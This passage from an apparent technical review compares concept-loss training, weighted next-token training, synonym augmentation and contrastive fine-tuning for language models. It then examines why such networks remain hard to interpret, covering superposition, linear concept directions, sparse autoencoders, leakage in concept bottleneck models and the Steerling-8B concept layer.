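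Conceptizer predicts the words it targets much better. At the 5,154 test positions with a concept target, perplexity fell from 1,015 to 369. But the test text has 9.7 million tokens, so this gain lowers the average loss by only about 0.0005. The increase in loss at the other positions is about 150 times as large. Reducing the weight of the concept loss from 0.6 to 0.3 lowered overall perplexity to 18.89, still a point above next-token training, while raising the weight to 1 increased it to 19.71.

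Part of Conceptizer's drop in performance comes from words of several tokens, such as "embeddable", for which it provides no target. On a sample of 3,468 such words, the loss per word was 0.17 higher with Conceptizer than with next-token training, so the probability of getting the whole word right was about 16% lower.

The results of Iyer and colleagues on familiar text are similar. They report that one augmented model, trained with hypernyms from a prompted model, had the lowest perplexity on every test set. This is true if each method may use its best training text. When the training and test text came from the same single source, however, the ordinary model in the hypernym comparison always did best:

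| Training and test text | Ordinary training | Best augmented model | Best concept-loss model |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | 85.1 | 89.7 | 333.2 |
| News | 37.0 | 39.0 | 189.8 |
| Scientific abstracts | 58.1 | 61.0 | 210.0 |

Augmentation performed best on the mixture of all three, with a perplexity of 55.5 compared with 63.3. The averaged concept loss performed much worse in every case.

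### Small gains on knowledge and sentiment

Perplexity is a poor guide to a model's usefulness, so slightly higher perplexity might be acceptable if the model answered questions better. Zheng and Shani tested whether it did on four sets of multiple-choice science questions, counting the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. Conceptizer scored 0.54 to 1.90 points higher than next-token training, with an average gain of 1.2 points, and the gain was statistically reliable in every model except Llama 8B.

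On nine tests of sentiment, emotion and toxicity, the gain was 0.46 to 1.01 points and reliable in all nine models. These tests score a simple classifier trained on the model's final-layer vectors, rather than answers from the model itself. The classifier is trained on 8 to 128 labelled examples per category and scored on how well it sorts new texts.

Part of these gains only repairs harm done by the extra training. On sentiment, next-token training left eight of the nine models below their original scores. Conceptizer's average advantage is 0.8 points over next-token training but only 0.4 over the original models. Llama 8B scored slightly higher on the science questions before any further training (68.96%) than after training with Conceptizer (68.57%). The comparison with next-token training is relevant to someone who already has to train on new text, but someone deciding whether to train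 at all needs the comparison with the original models.

Zhang and colleagues also found what they describe as a small gain on science questions. Their models improved more clearly on 15 tests of short-text vectors, which cover classification, clustering, duplicate detection and ranking. When trained on C4 with concept sets from the embedding method, the models scored 1.4 points higher on average than with next-token training. Across both text collections and both kinds of concept set, concept training did better in 35 of 36 comparisons. The one clear exception among the tests was a hierarchical clustering of scientific papers, where repeated scores for the same model varied too much to show a difference.

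Conceptizer did not reproduce this wider benefit. Its average on a suite of 40 vector tests was almost identical to that of next-token training. In all nine models, it was worse than next-token training at deciding whether two texts are duplicates or paraphrases, by 0.9 points on average. This is surprising, because training on synonyms should help a model recognise two wordings of the same meaning.

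Neither study found a clear gain on commonsense questions, such as choosing the likelier ending of a story. Conceptizer, next-token training and the original model each scored best for three models. The only reliable difference between Conceptizer and next-token training was a lead of 1.78 points for the smallest Llama model. That lead came entirely from a 100-question test, where about five more correct answers would produce it.

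Zhang and colleagues suggest that grouping words by meaning could sharpen the facts and vocabulary that science questions depend on, while commonsense questions depend on unstated expectations about the world. The gain may also come from the scoring method. Holtzman and colleagues' correction for common wordings had greatly raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, one of these science tests, and lowered it on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. Conceptizer had the best OpenBookQA score in all nine models. A concept loss may therefore change how a model spreads probability over possible wordings without teaching it any science.

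### The best of 32 models

Iyer and colleagues make a stronger claim, that their concept models were consistently better than every baseline on seven benchmarks. In their own table, however, concept models had the best score on only five, with leads of at most 2.3 points. On hate speech, the two kinds of model tied at 90.51%. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an ordinary model trained on the mixture of texts had the best score, 87.22%, compared with 85.47% for the best concept model.

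Those leads come from comparing the best of the table's 32 concept models with the best of its nine baselines, which gives concept training more chances of a lucky result. Luck probably mattered, because each model had only 100 steps of fine-tuning, on about 800 examples in total. SNLI accuracy ranged from 33%, equivalent to guessing, to 87%.

Averaging over the models gives a fairer comparison. On SNLI, the 16 models trained with the concept loss averaged 61%, and the eight trained by next-token prediction averaged 83%. Several of the concept-loss models evidently failed to learn the task at all. Repeating the fine-tuning several times for each model would show which of the smaller differences are real.

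### More weight on the same words

Weighted next-token training, which gives no credit for synonyms, shows how much of these gains depends on them.

Zheng and Shani trained the smallest model of each family with extra weight on the observed word instead of the concept loss, at the same positions and with the same overall strength. The table shows accuracy on the science questions and perplexity over all tokens, from one training run per model.

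| Model | Next-token training | Weighted training | Conceptizer | Perplexity, weighted | Perplexity, Conceptizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 58.01% | 59.45% | 59.22% | 19.66 | 19.31 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.01% | 64.76% | 65.36% | 14.73 | 14.48 |
| Falcon3 1B | 62.26% | 64.39% | 63.95% | 18.25 | 17.38 |

Weighted training averages 62.9% and Conceptizer 62.8%, so the simpler method produced the whole gain. The two were also within 0.2 points on sentiment in every model, and weighted training was slightly ahead on commonsense in two of the three. These results count against both explanations of the gain on science questions, at least for Conceptizer, because weighted training rewards only the observed word, which should neither organise synonyms better nor reduce competition between wordings. Practice on content words in educational web pages may be enough to produce the gain.

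Conceptizer did damage overall prediction less than weighted training, and it raised the probability of synonyms more. The comparison also favours weighted training in one respect, because its extra weight went to positions that the labelling had selected, where the judge had found at least one synonym. Picking nouns, verbs and adjectives with an ordinary part-of-speech tagger would cost almost nothing, but Zheng and Shani did not test whether it works as well.

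Zhang and colleagues chose the words this way. They tried weights from 2 to 100, and a weight of 5 came closest to their concept models in overall perplexity. The weighted models agreed less with human similarity ratings, but Zhang and colleagues did not report the models' results on science questions, so the two studies do not conflict. Extra weight seems to be enough to gain a point on multiple-choice tests, while the gain in similarity scores seems to need synonyms.

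### Synonyms in the training text

Synonym augmentation needs the same concept sets as a concept loss but no change to the training program. Zhang and colleagues made four new versions of each original sequence by replacing every content word with a random member of its concept set, which gave them five times as much text. They trained one group of models for the same number of steps as the concept models and another group for five times as many.

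The shorter training worked better, so the extra computation did not help. Even with it, the augmented models scored below the concept-trained ones on similarity, the short-text vector tests and science questions.

Zhang and colleagues present this as a comparison with the best method of Iyer and colleagues, but that method replaced one noun at a time. Replacing every content word at once, as this test did, lets mistakes accumulate. If 5% of replacements were wrong, which is an invented but modest figure, a version with 47 replaced words would have only a 9% chance of containing no mistake. A concept loss avoids this problem because the model still reads the original text, and the synonyms affect only which predictions are rewarded. Augmentation with one replacement per copy might do better than the version tested here.

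### Contrastive fine-tuning

Contrastive fine-tuning is a much more direct way to train sentence vectors to match human judgement. It uses triplets made up of a starting sentence, a second that follows from it and a third that contradicts it. For example, Iyer and colleagues list the SNLI pair "Two men on a roof with snow shovels" and "They are clearing snow". A contradicting sentence could be "They are asleep".

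Training raises the cosine similarity of the matching pair and lowers that of the contradicting pair. For a single triplet, the usual loss is:

contrastive loss = −log( e^(m/t) / (e^(m/t) + e^(c/t)) )

Here m is the cosine for the matching pair, c is the cosine for the contradicting pair, and t is a small constant that magnifies the difference between them. Suppose m is 0.60, c is 0.65 and t is 0.05. Dividing the difference of −0.05 by t gives −1, so the fraction is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training changes the cosines to 0.80 and 0.60, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. In practice, the denominator also includes sentences from other triplets in the same batch, which the model also learns to push away.

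Zhang and colleagues applied this method to all their models, using 50,000 triplets from SNLI and the similar but more varied MNLI. They froze each model and trained a new low-rank adapter on top. The table shows similarity scores averaged over the nine models. In these results, the earlier training used text from C4 and concept sets from the embedding method.

| Earlier training | Before contrastive fine-tuning | After |
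|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.4 | 80.1 |
| Next-token training | 50.3 | 79.8 |
| Concept training | 51.8 | 79.9 |
| Random synonyms, λ = 0.25 | 47.2 | 79.8 |
| Random synonyms, λ = 1 | 40.3 | 79.9 |

After contrastive fine-tuning, the benefit of concept training disappeared, and so did the harm from random synonyms. In the most extreme case, Qwen 3 1.7B had fallen to 18.94 after training on random synonyms, and contrastive fine-tuning raised it to 79.90, slightly above the concept-trained version at 79.77. Within each C4-trained model, the five versions ended no more than 0.86 points apart. Some of that spread is noise, since two runs from the same original Qwen 3 8B ended at 82.15 and 81.72.

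The gap also nearly closed on the 15 tests of short-text vectors, where the original models' average rose from 43.7 to 64.9 and the concept-trained models' average rose from 46.0 to 65.0. Of the five versions of Llama 3B, the one trained only on random synonyms had the best final score (67.45).

The model trained on random synonyms went from 18.94 to 79.90 after training on 50,000 triplets, so it had probably not lost its knowledge of what sentences mean. The random synonyms had mostly changed how that knowledge appears in the final-layer vectors, and the small improvement from real synonyms may also be mostly a change in those vectors. Anyone who wants an embedding model, for tasks such as finding duplicates or grouping documents, can apply contrastive fine-tuning to the original model and skip the concept training.

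The comparison favours the contrastive method in two ways. People wrote the matching and contradicting sentences, so the method learns from human judgements about meaning, while the concept sets came from the models themselves. SNLI and part of the similarity tests also both consist of image captions, so some of the test text resembles the training text. But these triplets already exist and are free to use, and neither advantage could plausibly explain most of a 31-point gain.

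Concept training could still help where such triplets are scarce, for example in a language without a collection like SNLI. A concept-trained model might keep its initial advantage if it were given 500 triplets instead of 50,000. Zhang and colleagues tested only 50,000, and they leave better ways of combining the two methods to future work.

The result also gives little evidence about how contrastive fine-tuning affects text generation. The method trains a model to position its sentence vectors, not to predict the next word, and Zhang and colleagues measured neither perplexity nor question answering afterwards. It might make the model worse at generating text. A user can avoid this by switching the adapter off to generate text and on to compare sentences, but then the fine-tuning has no effect on the generated text. It therefore does not replace concept training for someone who hopes to improve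 the model's writing.

There is hardly any evidence for or against using concept training for text generation. In the science and commonsense tests, models choose among given answers, and the other tests use only the models' vectors, so the concept-trained models did not have to write anything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore free generation. A direct test would have people compare passages without knowing whether each came from a model trained with a concept loss, with extra weight on content words, or with next-token prediction alone.

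### The methods side by side

Gains for the language models are averages over next-token training unless the table gives another comparison.

| Method | Input needed | Cost | Gain | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed concept loss (Zhang and colleagues) | Synonyms from the model's own predictions | 0.5 to 2 hours on one A6000, plus building the concept sets | 1.6 points on sentence similarity, 1.4 on short-text vectors, a small gain on science questions | 1 to 2 points of overall perplexity |
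| Conceptizer (Zheng and Shani) | About 19.5 million responses from large models, now reusable | 7 to 20 hours on one H100, 1% to 8% more than next-token training | 1.2 points on science questions, 0.8 on sentiment, none on sentence similarity | Overall perplexity of 19.31 instead of 17.85 for Llama 1B; 0.9 points on detecting duplicates and paraphrases |
| Weighted next-token training | A choice of words to emphasise | Little more than next-token training | Same as Conceptizer on science questions and sentiment in three small models | Higher overall perplexity than Conceptizer; lower similarity scores than the summed loss |
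| Synonym augmentation | The same synonyms as a concept loss | Five times as much text, though not necessarily more training steps | Less than the summed loss on similarity, short-text vectors and science questions | Often higher perplexity on familiar text |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 50,000 sentence triplets written by people | One additional adapter | 31 points on sentence similarity and 21 on short-text vectors, compared with the original models | Effect on text prediction unknown |
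| Concept bottleneck for birds (Koh and colleagues) | 112 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs | 1.3 million human judgements | A person can inspect and correct the concept scores | 2.4 to 6.8 points of accuracy compared with an ordinary network |

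## Why do networks trained with a concept loss remain hard to interpret?

A concept loss depends only on a network's output probabilities, and many different internal computations can produce the same probabilities. The loss therefore does not specifically favour internal features organised in a way people can follow. Training on concepts might still produce such features, but the main experiments on word-set losses did not test this.

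### What interpreting a network would require

To interpret how a model predicts "placed" in the sentence "this sticker can be placed here", a researcher would first look for an internal feature that represents the concept, which could be a single neuron or a direction in the network's activations. The feature should be active before "placed", "put" and "attached" in many different sentences, and inactive elsewhere.

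The researcher would then switch the feature off and check that all three words become less likely while the probabilities of most others stay about the same. This check matters because the feature might track something else, such as the word "sticker". Such a feature would be active before "placed" in this sentence, but switching it off would not make "put" less likely in a sentence about plates.

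### The loss depends only on the output

Suppose two networks both give "placed" a probability of 0.20, "put" 0.10 and "attached" 0.05. The first has one internal feature for putting something somewhere, which raises all three words. The second has three unrelated rules, one for each word. The summed concept loss is −log 0.35 = 1.05 for both networks, and it pushes their output scores in the same way. Training then adjusts the computation each network already has, which is one feature in the first and three rules in the second.

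A network's features can also become unreadable without any change in its output. For example, a final layer might have two numbers, where the first represents "putting something somewhere" and the second represents "needs a past participle". In one context they are 1 and 2. The score for "put" is 3 times the first plus the second, which makes 5. If the two numbers are replaced with their sum and their difference, 3 and −1, and the weights are changed to 2 and 1, the score is still 6 − 1 = 5, and it stays the same in every other context too. Neither number has a clear meaning any more, but any loss based on the output is the same for both versions. The concept loss therefore does not limit this kind of mixing, though some operations inside real networks do, because they act on each number separately.

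A derivation by Zheng and Shani shows the same for Conceptizer. At any single step, its concept loss pushes the output scores exactly as an ordinary loss over words would with a particular mixture of words as its target. In the sun example, the mixture is about 51% "safety", 34% "protection", 10% "prevention" and 3% "care", with the rest spread over other words. The mixture changes as the model learns, but the layers below the output never receive a signal that refers to concepts.

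The readable part of Conceptizer is the list of words attached to each concept. A person can look up the words in concept 1450 and see how much probability a model gives to it. That probability is a weighted sum of word probabilities, so it can be computed for any model whose word probabilities are available. Zheng and Shani computed it for the model before any concept training. It summarises the model's predictions but doesn't show how the model got to them from the context.

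A concept loss is no worse in this respect than next-token prediction, which also depends only on the network's output. It could even make a network easier to interpret by accident. If the network already has a feature that raises the probability of several synonyms at once, strengthening that feature may be the easiest way to reduce the loss. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require looking inside the network.

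### What a small adapter leaves in place

Most of these experiments also start from a trained network and change it only slightly. Conceptizer trains a low-rank adapter of width 16 on every attention and feed-forward matrix and leaves the output layer unchanged. For a matrix that takes in 4,000 numbers, the correction depends on at most 16 independent directions in the input, and the matrix treats the other 3,984 as before. Zhang and colleagues also train a low-rank adapter, on top of frozen 4-bit weights. If the original network's features were hard to interpret, most of them probably still are.

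A small correction can still have large effects. For example, training on random synonyms sharply lowered similarity scores. The argument also doesn't apply to every study, since Iyer and Shani updated all the weights of their models.

### Three colours in two neurons

A network's neurons would be easier to interpret if each one stood for a single thing. Often they don't, and one explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and only two neurons. One way to fit them in is to give each colour its own direction, with the three directions spread evenly around a circle:

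| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Red, green and blue as read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

To read a colour back, the network multiplies the two neuron values by that colour's pair of numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. This is the decoder from the toy model in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), with its adjustable constant set to zero. It recovers any single colour perfectly, but two colours together come back at half strength. All three cancel out, so the decoder gives the same output for white as for black.

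The arrangement works well if the colours rarely appear together, but the neurons are hard to interpret individually. A value of −0.5 on neuron 1 could mean green or blue, and a value of 0.5 could mean red with green, red with blue, or a faint red.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. They warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains how larger numbers of features can share space. A nonlinear decoder can suppress small amounts of interference between features, but it also shrinks the values it should keep. A linear decoder that has to handle every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the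 number active at once, so doubling that number requires nearly four times the width.

A concept loss penalizes superposition only when the overlap between features makes predictions worse, which is equally true of next-token prediction. Giving every feature its own neuron would also take many more neurons, and these methods don't add any. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, suggests that superposition may even be desirable, because it lets a model represent more concepts with limited compute. The review adds that networks whose neurons each have one meaning have proved difficult to build, and may be impractical without orders of magnitude more compute.

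Concept training treats several words as one, but this does not necessarily reduce the number of features a model needs, because the model must still recognise each of those words in its input and select one for its output. Conceptizer also leaves most positions without a concept target.

### Does next-token prediction already learn readable concepts?

Superposition makes single neurons hard to read, but concepts could still be readable as directions across many neurons. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue in *I Predict Therefore I Am* that ordinary next-token prediction already produces such directions. If they are right, a model may not need a concept loss to represent concepts readably.

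They assume that hidden concepts, such as a text's topic or language, generate the text, and that each concept has a fixed set of possible values. The true probability of the next token then depends on the context only through the probabilities of these hidden concepts. A trained model computes the same probability from its final-layer vector. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the vector gives:

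final-layer vector ≈ A × (log-probabilities of all concept combinations, given the context) + constant

Suppose the only thing in doubt is whether a text is English or French. As the evidence for French grows, the network's vector moves in one fixed direction, in proportion to log(probability of French / probability of English). This log is 0 when the two are equally likely, 2.2 when French has a probability of 90%, and 4.6 at 99%. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's vectors, could read the language from this direction. Adding the direction to the vector should also push the model towards writing French.

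The result needs several assumptions:

- The model has enough data and capacity, and trains well enough, for its probabilities to match the true ones.
- The output vectors for different tokens vary enough to cover every dimension of the final layer.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the hidden concepts.
- Replacing one next token with another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, whether or not the context is known.

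The second assumption is mild, since randomly initialised networks almost always satisfy it. The third is much stronger, and Liu, Gong and colleagues themselves point out that a writer's intent or tone may never show in the text.

Their check of the third assumption is too weak to support or refute it. They trained probes for 27 concepts, scaled each example's 27 results to add up to 1, and measured how much was left after removing the largest share. The theorem assumes that this remainder is close to 0. They report a remainder of 0.747 and call it small, but only 5% of examples had a lower one. In the other 95%, the leading concept had at most about a quarter of the total. Their estimate of the overall error is low, between 0.02 and 0.09, partly because the formula multiplies by |log 0.747|, which is only 0.29. With a remainder of 0.01, which would fit the theorem better, the same formula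 would give errors as high as 1.35. The 27 concepts are also not mutually exclusive, so a single concept was unlikely to have most of the total.

The experiments on language models are more convincing. For each of the 27 concepts, Liu, Gong and colleagues used pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as masculine and feminine or singular and plural. They calculated the average difference between the vectors for the two words in a pair, and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of word apart. Each probe's direction matched the average difference for its own concept much better than the average differences for other concepts. This held in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models, and also when they used different pairs for the average and the probe, but not when they shuffled the probe's labels. Eight new contrasts, including "authentic" and "fake", gave the same pattern.

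This is good evidence that some concepts correspond to directions, but it doesn't make the whole network readable. The formula has one entry for every combination of concept values. With 27 yes-or-no concepts there are 134 million combinations, which the matrix A must compress into a vector of a few thousand numbers. In general, nobody could recover every concept from such a vector. The mathematics also applies to whatever hidden variables generated the text, whether or not people would recognise them, so calling them "human-interpretable" is an assumption.

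The theorem might not apply to a model trained only with the summed concept loss. That loss doesn't determine how probability is divided among synonyms, so the model's probabilities need not match the true ones, and the first assumption fails. Keeping some next-token prediction in training avoids this problem.

### How well autoencoders recover concepts

A linear probe can find a concept only if someone has named it and collected examples. A sparse autoencoder, which CoCoMix uses to get its concepts, learns features without needing labels. Ideally, each feature would match one concept.

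Liu, Gong and colleagues compared four kinds of autoencoder on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. For each concept, they searched for the feature whose activity correlated best with the probe's probabilities. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives results for the largest model.

| Concept | Worst autoencoder | Best autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun and possessive ("he", "his") | 0.91 | 0.995 |
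| Adjective and comparative | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Male and female | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Small and big | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Thing and part | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Average of all 27 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.77 means the best-matching feature explains about 59% of the variation in the probe's probabilities. The autoencoders did worst on some of the contrasts that depend on meaning, which are closest to what a concept loss is meant to teach. Many of the others involve translation or grammar, such as adding "-ing" to a verb.

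Even these scores may be too high. A search through many features will sometimes find a good match by chance, especially for the pronouns, which had very few examples. The probe's probabilities are only an estimate of what the model represents. The test also doesn't alter any features to see whether the output changes, so it covers only the first half of what interpretation requires.

Autoencoders might still do better with different training. Liu, Gong and colleagues got the best average with their own version, which also encourages features to reflect relationships between concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction, but sparse methods can still find part of their structure. None of the autoencoders in this comparison came from a model trained with a concept loss, so the results don't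 show whether such a loss would help autoencoders find interpretable features.

### Larger internal changes were not more useful

In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues and Zheng and Shani use text vectors, task scores and output probabilities, rather than identifying an internal feature and then changing it. Iyer and Shani came closer to examining internal features in October 2026, but they trained with next-token prediction on text with replaced words, not with a concept loss.

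Iyer and Shani used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the final layer of each trained model with that of the original Llama-3-8B. CKA measures whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar to one another. A score of 1 means the patterns of similarity match perfectly, and lower scores mean they differ more. The comparison covers only the models trained with hypernyms (broader terms) and their controls.

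The table separates the controls, which trained on repeated copies of the original sentences, from the models trained with replacement words. The last column gives the change in accuracy relative to the matching controls, averaged over seven classification tasks and four sets of training text.

| Words replaced | CKA, controls | CKA, with replacements | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
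| Nouns | 0.821 | 0.784 | −0.8 points |
| Verbs | 0.805 | 0.812 | +1.6 points |
| Adjectives | 0.799 | 0.786 | −0.8 points |
| All three | 0.760 | 0.736 | −0.5 points |

The models moved furthest from the original when all three parts of speech were replaced and least when only verbs were. Only verb replacement improved average accuracy. Iyer and Shani conclude that the usefulness of the training depends less on how much the representations change than on what changes in them.

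However, most of the drop was unrelated to concepts. The controls for all three parts of speech had already fallen to 0.760, perhaps because they trained on more repeated sentences. Iyer and Shani's headline averages, 0.743 for all three and 0.810 for verbs, include the controls. About two thirds of the gap between those averages appears in the controls alone.

The advantage for verbs is also fragile. It is largest, at 4.5 points, after training on scientific abstracts. In that setting, Iyer and Shani report a gain of 30.9 points on GLUE, one of the seven tasks, which could account for 4.4 of the 4.5 points.

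Iyer and Shani also trained linear probes to identify nouns, verbs and adjectives from the model's vectors. Compared with the original model, probe accuracy at the final layer was 1.52 points higher in the controls, 1.46 points higher with replacements from a prompted model and 1.76 points higher with replacements from WordNet. Ordinary training therefore produced nearly all of the improvement. The largest gain over the matching controls was 0.45 points, when WordNet supplied replacements for all three parts of speech. Iyer and Shani give no margin of error for that difference.

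Neither measurement shows whether the models became easier to interpret. CKA ignores rotations of the vectors, so it can't detect whether a concept has its own neuron or is spread over thousands. The probes test only grammar, and a model could separate nouns from verbs perfectly without having any feature that "coach" and "trainer" share. A better test would probe for particular meanings and then change the directions the probes find.

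### Agreement with people and readable units

A vision model can come to judge similarity more as people do without its individual units becoming easier to understand. Muttenthaler and colleagues made AligNet's teacher model agree with people much more by transforming only its output vectors, which left every unit inside the network unchanged.

It is less clear whether the students became easier to interpret, because training could change all their weights. Since AligNet brought pictures of animals closer together, a probe for "animal" might work better, and some units might respond more consistently to animals. But the similarity comparisons use the whole vector, so the students could have spread the category over many units that each respond to several unrelated things.

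Researchers could test whether learning from human choices makes a network's units more predictable. They could show people the pictures that most strongly activate a unit, ask them which of two new pictures will activate it more, and compare the results for the original students, students of the ordinary teacher and AligNet students. To test whether the units people understood best explain the network's decisions, researchers could switch those units off and check whether the network's answers change as people expected.

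## Does an explicit concept layer make a network readable?

An explicit concept layer lets a person see how a network combines named concepts into an answer. It does not show how the network computes the concept scores, and a score can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. The largest test so far is a language model with 33,732 named concepts. Its last step is readable in this limited sense, but its developers do not report how much the named concepts contribute to each prediction.

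### Two birds with black wings

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to tell blackbirds from crows. Both have black wings, but the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.6 for every blackbird and 0.7 for every crow. Anyone reading the scores would take both to mean "present". The label predictor can still separate the birds with one weight and one constant:

crow score = 100 × (black wings − 0.65)

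| Picture | "Black wings" | Crow score | Probability of "crow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbird | 0.6 | −5 | 1% |
| Crow | 0.7 | +5 | 99% |
| Blackbird, after a person corrects the score | 1 | +35 | almost 100% |

The model names every bird correctly, but the concept it uses, black wings, cannot distinguish the two species. Correcting the blackbird's score for black wings to its true value makes the model classify it as a crow. More training on the concept labels may not help. Even when the two birds score 0.98 and 0.99, which makes the concept loss almost zero, a larger weight on the score separates them just as well.

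Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that graded scores let a label predictor use information about the label or other concepts, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Correcting the concepts of a leaky model can lower its accuracy, according to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which cites Margeloiu and colleagues (2021). Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray model is consistent with this, since its grades got slightly worse when it received the true concept values.

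### What rounding fixes and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. Both birds then score 1 for black wings, and a predictor given only this concept is right half the time, as it should be, because the concept does not distinguish the two birds.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested for leakage on artificial datasets whose concept labels were designed to be uninformative about the class. A model with graded scores still reached high accuracy, which could only come from leakage. With rounded scores, accuracy dropped, as it should with uninformative labels.

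However, rounding also removes real uncertainty about a concept. In the earlier example of a blackbird with its beak in shadow, the model gave "yellow beak" a score of 0.40 and "blackbird" a probability of 45%. Rounding changes the beak score to 0, the same as for a bird whose beak is plainly black, and the probability of "blackbird" falls to 27%. The label predictor receives only the score, so it treats 0.40 the same way whether the number means "possibly yellow" or encodes the species.

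A compromise is to run the concept network several times with random units switched off, round the scores each time, and average the predictions. In the 2022 experiments this recovered some accuracy on datasets with ambiguous or overlapping concepts. Averaging unrounded scores gave higher accuracy on every dataset, but part of that advantage was leakage, since it appeared even when the concepts were uninformative.

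### Measuring leakage

Leakage cannot be detected from label accuracy, which it tends to raise, or from concept accuracy, as the two birds show. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that identifies men in photographs by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Several measures compare the predicted scores with the true concept values:

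- **Surplus accuracy** is how far the model exceeds the best accuracy that the true concepts allow. For the two birds it is 100% − 50% = 50 points. It can miss leakage in a model that also makes mistakes. If the true concepts allow 90%, a model that leaks its way from 80% to 88% has no surplus.
- **The gap between two simple classifiers** shows how much better the predicted scores identify the label than the true values do. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* repeats this comparison while adding one concept at a time, and counts only the gaps in favour of the predicted scores.
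- **Extra information** is how much the graded scores reveal about the label beyond the rounded ones. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage this way. If blackbirds and crows are equally common, it is one bit, enough to settle the answer completely.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) adds a score for how much each concept reveals about the others. It also compares pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage, and checks how they respond when someone corrects their concepts. The correction test matters most in practice because it reproduces what a doctor or birdwatcher would do with the model.

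A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, or how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true ones do, in four kinds of model. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of one number, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, belonged to a model that predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Each score comes from one training run, but the last result would hold in repeated runs, because training doesn't push a model to encode extra information about the label in concept scores it doesn't use.

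### Penalties and side channels

Some researchers add a penalty for leakage to the training loss. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the scores for "athletic performance" formed separate groups for different classes early in training, like the two birds' scores of 0.6 and 0.7, but later the groups almost merged. Leakage about the label fell from 0.208 to 0.145, about 70% of its earlier value. The typical error in the concept scores also roughly halved, from 0.220 to 0.107, which suggests that some of the merging came from better concept prediction.

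*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that limiting the information in the concept scores lowered two measures of leakage on three image datasets for every type of bottleneck model tested.

Leakage usually occurs because the list of concepts is incomplete, which penalties do not address. If two species differ only in their song or in a marking that nobody listed, a strict bottleneck cannot distinguish them. A side channel solves this by explicitly passing other information to the label predictor. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* exempts models with side channels from its surplus measure, since they can legitimately do better than the concepts allow, but *In Defense of Information Leakage* counts side channels as a route for leakage. A side channel at least allows the concept scores to represent only the concepts they are named after, but a reader then needs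 to know how much each answer depended on the side channel.

### Does the "yellow beak" score depend on the beak?

A concept score without leakage could still depend on the wrong part of the image. Koh and colleagues gave every image of a species the same concept labels, so a network can infer beak colour from plumage. If it does, its score will be wrong for a bird whose beak is an unusual colour.

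Standard training methods add to the problem. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, point out that training programs often crop pictures at random. If a crop removes the beak and the label still says "yellow beak", the network can reduce its loss only by predicting the colour from the rest of the bird. Covering the beak in test pictures would reveal this, because a score that depends on the beak should become uncertain.

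Many concept labels are wrong, and Penaloza and colleagues found that mislabelling reduced performance by as much as 25%. Their alternative to the usual concept loss multiplies each push by the probability the network gives to the label being wrong. If the network gives the labelled colour 90%, the push falls from 0.10 to 0.01. If it gives the labelled colour only 10%, perhaps because the label is wrong, the push falls only from 0.90 to 0.81. The method therefore mostly keeps the network from becoming overconfident, and a wrong label still has nearly its full effect on a network that disagrees with it. It still performed better than the usual loss on three datasets, with and without added label errors.

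### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They work at Guide Labs, which serves the model to users. Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64, instead of strictly from left to right.

The first step was to build a list of concepts. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open language model, tagged 44 million short passages, or chunks, with topics, styles and purposes. A clustering program grouped the 14 million distinct tags, Mistral named the groups, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. These range from broad themes to specialised topics, so they cover much more than the sets of interchangeable words in a concept loss. A smaller network then labelled the 1.5 trillion tokens of the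 training corpus.

Those labels are fairly loose. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately present", Mistral gave the assigned concepts an average rating of 2.94 in new chunks.

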